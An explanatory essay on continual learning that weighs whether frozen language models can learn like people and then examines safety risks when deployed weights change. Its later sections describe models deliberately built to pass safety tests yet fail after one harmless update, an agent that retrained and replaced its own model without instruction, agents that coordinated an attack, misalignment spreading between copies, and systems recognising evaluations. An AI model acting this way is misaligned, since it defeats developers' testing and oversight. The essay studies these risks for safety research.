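Suppose a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then puts linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A student's brain changes over several weeks of reading, so sentences that made no sense at first become clear. The model's weights would stay fixed,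 so every concept would be new to it each time it produced a token.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of AlphaZero and the Atari learner. But an imitator only has to reproduce the progress that results from the updates, not every update, and much of what gradient descent does may be unnecessary. In algorithm distillation, a frozen model improved from less experience than the learner it had imitated. So a good imitator may not need millions of steps, even if the original learner made millions of updates.

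The second premise holds for an ordinary transformer, but other networks have more room for change. One commenter on the argument describes a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. If the state held a billion numbers, it could store the weights of another network, and the recurrent network's own frozen weights would only have to contain the rule for updating the stored ones. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, but doubts that training would ever find such a rule or that the rule would run efficiently. If it did work, whether the stored weights counted as plastic weights would be largely a matter of terminology. Titans is already close to this boundary between state and weights, because its memory module consists of weights that change with each chunk of text.

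The third premise is that, within a single pass through a transformer, information can move to higher layers and later tokens but never to a lower layer. A commenter concludes that a transformer with $D$ layers can carry out at most about $D$ gradient steps in one pass, however long its context. This fits von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which used one layer per step.

Written reasoning removes that limit, because each token the last layer produces is fed back into the first. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens, its computation can be a million layers deep. The limit is then how much information each token carries back to the first layer. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers.

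Much of the argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, which produced the longest exchange in the comments. A critic suggested that a model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to how it processes text. The early layers could turn this explanation into a useful representation, which the transformer would store and use later, much as it uses knowledge in its weights. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing helpful explanations. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations and that the model's own notes would just be another textbook.

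The disagreement depends on whether reading a good explanation takes fewer layers than working out the idea. Suppose a model needs 20 layers to form each new concept from the one before. A model with 100 layers can then stack only five concepts in one pass. If a well-written note reduces the requirement to two layers per concept, the model can stack 50. Byrnes may be right that there is a limit to how many concepts a model can stack, but nobody has measured how high it is.

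There is little evidence on the fourth premise. Training produced gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' small networks without anyone programming it in. But Byrnes points out that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms choose among options that take only about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than the source code of a complete algorithm would take. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since gradient descent adjusts billions of weights without trying the possibilities one by one.

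Byrnes also objects that experiments like algorithm distillation don't separate learning a task from learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game may need only two, because the friend has revealed the opponent's weak point. He suggests training the imitator on recordings that stop before the original learner has finished improving. If the imitator, with its weights frozen, then plays better than anything in those recordings, it has learned how to learn.

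In a similar small-scale experiment, one commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and reported that the network kept learning successfully until step 100. That rule only requires tracking the number of tries and the average payout for each machine, which is far simpler than learning Breakout.

Critics of the stronger claim argue that most valuable work doesn't require new fields, and that AI research, for example, can still make many improvements using existing concepts. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks a person who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could complete many programming tasks without learning anything new, even tasks that take others eight hours. His argument therefore sets no clear limit on what frozen models can do with ideas people already have.

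### What other researchers expect

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. He expected it to remain a major obstacle to general intelligence for several years, according to the publication Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience that human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They say future agents would have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods instead of in short conversations. This claim is about where the learning signal comes from, and it doesn't by itself imply that weights must change after deployment, since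 AlphaZero learned from its own experience during training.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models at roughly current levels could transform the world even if they never learned continually. Mowshowitz and Patel can both be right, because a technology can have enormous effects without being able to learn every job.

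*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the case for relying on external memory to flight, which engineers achieved without copying the way birds flap their wings. It also raises a doubt similar to Byrnes's, that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has, while weight updates could create new ones.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

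By late November 2026, that forecast had not clearly come true. No widely used chatbot appeared to change its weights in use, and Beren Millidge still described continual learning as unsolved in a September interview with Patel. Douglas didn't mention weights, though, so someone who finds text memory good enough could say he was right. The computer scientist Bing Liu sets a higher standard, with three requirements, none of which plastic weights alone would meet. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb what it learned without overwriting old memories.

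In Patel's interview, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said much depends on how far today's transformers trained with reinforcement learning fall short of the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, an AI system might discover a better design, perhaps one with plastic weights, even though it could not learn that way itself.

### One model or a succession of models

A frozen model can also help train its successor. A commenter on Byrnes's argument points out that a line of models such as Claude has, in a sense, learned from its mistakes. When one version invents legal citations, users complain and developers train the next version to do so less often. If we treat the developer, its staff and its models as a single learner, that learner keeps improving even though every model it releases is frozen.

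The best evidence on how fast this can happen comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of uncertainty, is about a twofold speedup, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

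The acceleration is clear only in models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speedup to the use of AI but calls this figure uncertain. If the 80% applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before. People still directed the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human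 direction.

Caution is warranted because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the conclusions harder for others to check, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

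The study measures how quickly new models improve on old ones, not how quickly any one model learns. A successor can benefit from better data, better algorithms and code that its predecessor helped write, but it doesn't automatically receive what the predecessor learned while deployed, such as the quirks of one hospital's scheduling system.

A succession of models also learns with a delay, because a new lesson cannot enter any weights until the next training run. At the pace of Anthropic's recent unreleased models, the delay would be a month or two. That is too long for a robot that has just damaged its leg, but very short compared with a scientific career. Retraining every two months would give 600 rounds of weight updates over Byrnes's 100 sealed years.

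Byrnes would not count this as an exception to his argument, since retraining changes weights. He doubts that a closed group of language models could keep inventing useful concepts and training them into its own weights, but accepts that such a system would be a genuine continual learner if it worked. METR's findings show that frozen assistants can speed up learning through weight updates. They don't show that the updates are unnecessary or that the process would continue without people.

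### The Riemann Hypothesis as a test case

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. But Alpöge released this one as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

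The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. They also certified that the theorem in the code is the Riemann Hypothesis, which Lean can't confirm by itself.

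The proof is therefore very likely correct, even though few people, if any, understand all of it. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), on 25 November the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not recognized it. The institute offers a $1 million prize but requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

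Generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so this was superhuman performance by Alpöge and Claude together. It is harder to say how much of it was learning. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had contributed.

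Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November that Alpöge says Claude compiled. If it covers the whole project, Alpöge and Claude went from an early idea to a proof in six weeks, much faster than mathematicians usually develop arguments of this size.

This counts against a strong reading of Byrnes's position, that language models can only repeat what they have seen, but it is weaker evidence against what he actually claims. The transformations in the chain, called theta lifts, already existed, so the proof may be a new and very long combination of known concepts. An expert also chose the direction, so the work was not independent of people. Lean could reject mistakes throughout, which Byrnes regards as an important difference from how mathematics developed, because people invented whole fields without a program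 to check them.

The size of the proof suggests how a model could get so far without storing everything in its weights. The original version has about 17 million lines. Even at five tokens a line, that is 85 million tokens, more than 40 times what fits in a context window of 2 million. Claude can't have had the whole proof in context at once unless its window was far larger. But once Lean has checked a result, a later step can cite its one-line statement without repeating the reasoning. The Lean files could therefore have served as an external memory that Claude never needed to understand as a whole. Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic has since used Claude to reduce the proof to 76,000 lines. That version might well fit in a single context window.

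None of this shows whether the weights changed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude Alpöge used, and there appears to be no public account of whether the same weights were used throughout. A single frozen model may have done all the work with the help of files. Alpöge may instead have switched to a newer model partway through, since one of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in September or October. Or Anthropic may have trained a model on the problem itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has worked this way, updating its weights on variations of a hard problem while trying to prove it. Only the first possibility would be evidence that a model can make discoveries at this level without weight updates along the way.

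Other results from 2026 leave the same gap. According to Hindustan Times, papers that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published in September showed that some equations of fluid motion can fail under a smooth external force. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with such a force. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. A record of which model versions worked on each proof, and whether any trained on it, would be more informative about the need for plastic weights than another solved problem.

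### An observation that would decide the question

Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra would be the most direct test, and he says nobody has done it. Linear algebra is difficult to keep out of the training data because traces of it appear throughout physics, statistics and computing. A smaller field, or one that researchers invent for the test, would be easier to exclude.

The researchers would give the same textbooks to two copies of the model. One would have frozen weights but could write unlimited notes. The other could also train on the books and on its own work. Both would get the same amount of computation, and a group of strong students would study the same material for comparison. The tests would cover concepts that build on each other from chapter to chapter, then require results that none of the books contain.

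The frozen copy's performance as the concepts accumulate would decide the question. If it keeps improving, matches the copy with plastic weights and overtakes the best students, superhuman learning doesn't require plastic weights. If it stalls at some depth while the other copy continues, Byrnes is right about frozen transformers, and the depth would show how much his limit matters. If both copies stall, something other than plasticity is limiting them.

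Researchers would also need a model of the same size that had the field in its training data from the beginning. If that model could not solve the later problems either, the network would be too weak for the test. The experiment is expensive because it needs strong models, and each one requires its own pretraining run.

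## What happens to safety when deployed weights keep changing?

If a model's weights keep changing after a safety test, the results may soon describe a version that nobody uses any more. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built language models that passed standard safety tests but failed badly after a single update on harmless data. It is much less certain whether a model's goals would change during ordinary use.

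### Why tests assume a fixed model

When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it expects the developer to release the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, to show how a model can change after testing. CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After its release, it learns from its users, some of whom are security researchers discussing real vulnerabilities. Six months later, it may contain much more information about attacks than it did during the tests.

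CodeBot's refusals may weaken too. Suppose 98 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, all 100 will reward it for giving in, including the two with harmful aims. CodeBot could therefore become less safe without anyone attacking it.

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, so little later training can overwrite this behavior. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning during deployment would remove it. Refusals depend on the same weights as other skills, so a model can forget them in the same way. In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning models, such as reinforcement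 learning after pretraining, assume a single base model that doesn't change.

Another precaution is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, but a model that learns during use could come across the same material later. The developer could filter the data the model learns from during use, although an attacker might supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time. That is harder to detect than a complete dataset uploaded for fine-tuning.

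### Same answers, different reactions to training

In work presented at ICML, Bakman and colleagues studied black-box tests, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs. They start with a list of forbidden answers, such as usable instructions for building a bomb. They call a model aligned if it never gives any of these answers. It is robust to a set of training data if it still gives none after one gradient step on that data, whatever the size of the step.

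They prove that no black-box test can establish robustness, even with an unlimited number of questions. As in the earlier example of two weights in a row, different weights can produce exactly the same answers, but they may react differently to training. Suppose one network has the weights 2 and 3, another has 1 and 6, and another has 0.1 and 60. All three multiply the input by 6, so no question can tell them apart. Each then takes one gradient step on the same example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 5. With a learning rate of 0.05 and half the squared error as the loss, their outputs for this input change as follows:

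| Weights before the step | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 1 and 6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 and 60 | 6 | −174 |

The proof applies the same idea to the last layer of a larger network. It writes the layer as a product of two matrices, $W_2W_1$, then replaces them with $W_2A$ and $A^{-1}W_1$. Because $A$ cancels out, the network's answers stay the same, but its gradients change. Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, they can choose $A$ so that one gradient step on a given set of data makes the network produce a forbidden answer of their choice. The number of forbidden answers they can hide this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden units.

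The theorem shows that for almost any update, there is a model that passes every black-box test and then fails after that update. It doesn't show that a single model would fail after every update, because the right $A$ depends on the training data and the learning rate. It also doesn't show how often such models arise. Inspecting the weights might reveal something odd, like the 0.1 and 60 in the example, and testing the model again after the update would reveal the failure.

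### Models built to fail after one update

To show that language models can hide failures like this, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. During training, they simulated an update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and adjusted the weights so that the model answered well before the update and badly after it.

The table shows how these models did on three measures before and after one real update. The first is the percentage of safe replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The second, a test of honesty, is the percentage of trivia questions answered correctly. The third is a score for revealing facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, where 100 means full recovery. Those facts were about fictional authors and stood in for private information.

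| Data for the update | Llama: safe replies | Llama: trivia | Llama: private facts | Mistral: safe replies | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: private facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 | 94.8 | 61.4 | 0 |
| Same Alpaca examples | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 100 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9.4 | 8.1 | 100 | 23.2 | 14.1 | 100 |
| Dolly (other instructions) | 22.3 | 52.6 | 100 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
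| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3 | 54.9 | 0 | 85.3 | 52.8 | 0 |

The same updates changed the original Llama's scores by less than two percentage points. The original Mistral's share of safe replies on AdvBench fell by up to 6.6 points, but the model was otherwise fairly stable. The models built to fail kept most of their general abilities after the update, so general damage doesn't fully explain their unsafe answers.

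The failures mostly disappeared when the researchers updated the models on mathematics problems, which differ a lot from Alpaca's instructions. The researchers also trained a separate version of each model for each of three step sizes, and the trick didn't work with the smallest. Those versions did poorly on the tests before the update and barely changed after it.

Bakman and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B random sequences that it should reveal only after an update. They trained low-rank adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the number of sequences the model could hide rose roughly in proportion to the rank. They describe this as an effect of model scale, but they varied only the size of the adapter on a single model. The theorem suggests that larger models can hide more, but the experiment didn't test that or use harmful behaviour.

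Bakman and colleagues built these models to show what is possible and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. The result is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model downloaded from someone it doesn't trust. The researchers acknowledge that a broad enough test might expose their models, which didn't use the exact construction from the proof. But they point out that an attacker could make a model pass any known test by training it on that test's questions.

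Milder versions of the problem may occur without an attacker. The paper cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples removed much of a model's safety training. In another study, ten harmless examples were enough if the model overfitted them. The paper also cites defences against such updates, but later work got around them.

### Training data the developer doesn't choose

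The LessWrong post describes three ways a model's goals could change during deployment. The most direct is training on whatever its work provides. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. During deployment, the model would instead learn to do well at its job, and some jobs reward dishonesty. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or salespeople who learn to manipulate customers.

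This route has the best evidence, because experiments show that the choice of training data can weaken refusals. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model misbehave more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. The post cites an experiment in which Wang et al. trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. This training arguably rewards deception.

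The post conjectures, without direct evidence, that ordinary work would supply enough of this kind of data to give a model lasting bad goals. A model may refuse fewer requests without having acquired a new goal. The post also suggests, again without direct evidence, that tasks lasting weeks could push models towards planning for long-term results.

An AI agent, rather than a developer, might start the training. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered future copies of itself, although nobody had told it to.

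### Reflection that revises values

A model might also change its values by thinking about them. The post calls one version of this "value systematization", the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to see one's earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, someone who starts with ordinary moral views might decide that welfare is what matters in all of them, and become a utilitarian. This might make them care more about animals, but an extreme version of the principle could justify killing to end suffering.

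The post gives several reasons why a model might reflect in this way. Its goals may conflict, as when an honest answer would be harmful, so it has to decide which matters more. It may encounter situations where people have no clear preferences. Some developers also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reflect on its core values and find that it genuinely endorses them.

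A new belief about the world could also undermine an old value. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that a person's identity over time consists only of psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. Similarly, a model that values conscious beings might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist and then have to work out what, if anything, it still values.

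A model without lasting memory loses its conclusions when a conversation ends. A continual learner could save them in text or in its weights and start from them next time. Small changes in each conversation could then add up to a large one.

This route is mostly conjecture, and the post says several other researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger such changes. A model can think about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. Good training before release might also give it values that it would keep after reflection. The post reports no experiment in which a model changed its main goals through reflection and then acted on the new ones in later tasks.

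### Spread between copies

Many copies of a model usually run at once. If they share a memory or weight updates, one copy's bad behaviour could spread to the others. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that such spread is the most plausible near-term way for a model to work consistently against its developer. Redwood considers this still quite unlikely with current models, because they are not reliable, stealthy or good enough at long-term planning.

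The problem could start with behaviour too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model develops a harmful goal in one conversation in 10,000. A test with 1,000 conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases in that time. If the goal concerns the distant future, a copy that has it has a reason to pass it on to other copies, which could then work towards it too. A copy without such a goal has less reason to influence the others.

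Some evidence suggests that behaviour can spread, but only through text. Redwood cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The LessWrong post describes chatbot personas that encouraged users to share prompts for recreating them elsewhere. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents shared messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

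None of these cases shows a harmful long-term goal spreading through changed weights. That would require one copy to influence the training of the others, either deliberately or because its behaviour ended up in the shared training data. Shared updates would make this easier, but there is no public example of it.

### Limiting the updates

According to the LessWrong post, these risks are much greater if updates are unbounded, meaning the weights can move arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift and retesting it if it goes further. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a stricter design in which the base model stays frozen and the system can change only a small adapter and the software around the model. A statistical check must approve each change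 and keep the total risk of error within a fixed limit.

A limit on total risk matters because small risks add up. Suppose a system proposes 100 harmful updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing a safety check. On average, five get through, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. To keep the chance of any getting through to 5%, each could have at most a 0.05% chance of passing. A check that strict would probably also reject many useful updates, so the system would learn more slowly.

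Choosing what to limit is also hard. Bakman and colleagues' models failed after one small step, so keeping weight changes small does not guarantee safety. Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in a model's answers predicted forgetting better than changes in its weights did. But a limit based on answers to ordinary questions could miss a change that affects only responses to harmful requests, so the developer would have to include such requests in the check.

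Bounded updates may also not be enough for the hardest tasks, such as research in mathematics or medicine. If unbounded systems turn out to be much more capable, competition could push companies to release them. According to the post, it is plausible that companies would instead use them internally and regularly release frozen copies after testing. The company's own staff would then still be working with a changing model.

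### Learning in text that people can read

Text is much easier to inspect and edit than weights, so people could search a text memory for dangerous information or bad advice and delete what they find. A text memory may also help an honest model explain its earlier decisions, because the model can look up what it did.

Frozen weights don't guarantee stable behaviour, however. According to MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns*, researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions tested a coding agent that refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% once it began drawing on its own memory. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of orders helped somewhat but didn't restore its original behaviour.

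Text is also easier to copy than weights. If everything that makes an agent harmful is in a few files, the agent could spread by giving those files to another model, without stealing any weights. And if the best way to do a job is hard to put into words, a developer that insists on storing what is learned as text will have a less capable system.

### Testing again and again

A developer could test a changing model at regular intervals. But if a full set of tests takes two weeks and the weights change daily, the tested version will be 14 updates old when the results arrive. Quick daily tests would catch some problems sooner but cover less. If each of a million users has a separate adapter, the developer can't test every version thoroughly and has to rely on samples.

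The system could also learn from the tests themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system might learn to recognise evaluations and behave better in them than in normal use. Developers can keep test conversations out of the training data by testing a copy and then discarding it, as researchers do with probing tasks when they measure plasticity. This won't help if developers keep selecting updates for their test scores.

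A system's memory makes realistic testing even harder. After months of work, an agent may act on a long chain of experiences that evaluators can't easily recreate before release. Evaluators could test copies of the deployed system, which would include its real memory, but they would then need access to users' private data.

Bakman and colleagues recommend testing how a model behaves after updates as well as before them. A developer could apply a typical update to a copy of the model and then ask it harmful questions. The choice of update data would matter, because general instructions revealed failures in their experiment that mathematics problems alone would almost entirely have missed.

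Researchers could also look inside the model. If they knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after every update whether those features still worked. This might reveal damage before the model gave a harmful answer, and could take less time than asking it thousands of questions. However, current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and researchers don't have mature tools for following such features through millions of updates.

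### Safety training during deployment

A developer could also repeat some safety training each time it updates the weights. The LessWrong post mentions a protocol in which a developer gives a model a small amount of character training, meant to preserve its values and personality, before redeploying it each day. Like replay, this requires extra computation with every update and may slow new learning.

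It may also fail to correct the behaviour that has changed. If a model has learned to hide mistakes from one company's accountants, training it on general examples of honesty might improve its answers to test questions without changing how it behaves at that company. The developer would need to find the problem, then create training examples similar enough to that situation to correct it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests keeping the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour fixed while the rest learns. Today's models have no clear division between these parts and the rest, and a fixed part can't guarantee a safe answer if the changing parts alter the signals it receives. Developers could design new models with a better separation, but they would have to show that it lasts through long training.

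### A model that resists correction

Continual learning could also make systems safer, because a developer could retrain a model as soon as it misbehaved in a new situation. The LessWrong post suggests that this might fix problems more reliably than the common practice of changing the model's standing instructions. It also warns that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach safe behaviour equally well.

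A model that has lost plasticity might be harder to corrupt, since harmful data would change it more slowly. But corrections would also take longer. If a fresh model needs 1,000 examples to unlearn a bad habit and a less plastic one needs 2,000, people will be exposed to the habit for longer.

Nikishin and colleagues found that heavy training on early experience could leave an agent unable to learn from better data later. A model could similarly pick up a bad habit while it still learns easily, then lose the plasticity it would need to unlearn it. This is an inference, because they measured rewards in simulated tasks, not safety.

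Losing plasticity isn't a dependable defence against harmful updates either. A network that learns new tasks poorly can still forget old ones, including its refusals. An attacker may also overcome slow learning with more data or a higher learning rate. Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining can make language models more sensitive to changes in their weights, so extra training doesn't necessarily protect what a model already does well. A developer that wants a model to resist harmful updates but accept corrections has to control who can train it and on what data.

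### Legal rules and developers' own policies

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says current rules, including the EU AI Act, assume that people can draw a line between development and deployment. The Act is more flexible than this for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 explicitly covers those that keep learning after release, and requires their providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if managers follow a program's biased recommendations and the program then learns from their decisions, it could become more biased.

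Article 43 covers the conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. But changes through continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. A provider that planned and documented that its program would learn new job titles could therefore let it do so without another assessment. If the program also began to rank applicants in ways the provider hadn't planned, the exemption wouldn't cover that change.

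This approach requires providers to know what their systems will learn. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that they can't find this out just by testing a system's answers before release. These two articles also apply only to high-risk systems. The Act doesn't automatically treat a general chatbot as high-risk, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Developers' safety frameworks have often tied new tests to increases in capability. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computation) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set its thresholds at a fourfold increase and six months of improvements. Both companies have since revised these documents. Such rules suit a series of separate releases, but a model that changed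 every day could go through about 180 updates in six months. It could also become less likely to refuse harmful requests without becoming more capable.

Redwood Research looked at whether companies' reports on particular models considered changes during deployment. Of the reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading between copies. The reports for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Anthropic argued that Mythos couldn't spread misalignment unnoticed because it wasn't good enough at carrying out secret long-term plans. Redwood largely agreed but expected that argument to stop being valid soon as models improved. It also criticised Anthropic's overall risk assessment for implicitly assuming a model's motivations would stay the same throughout deployment.
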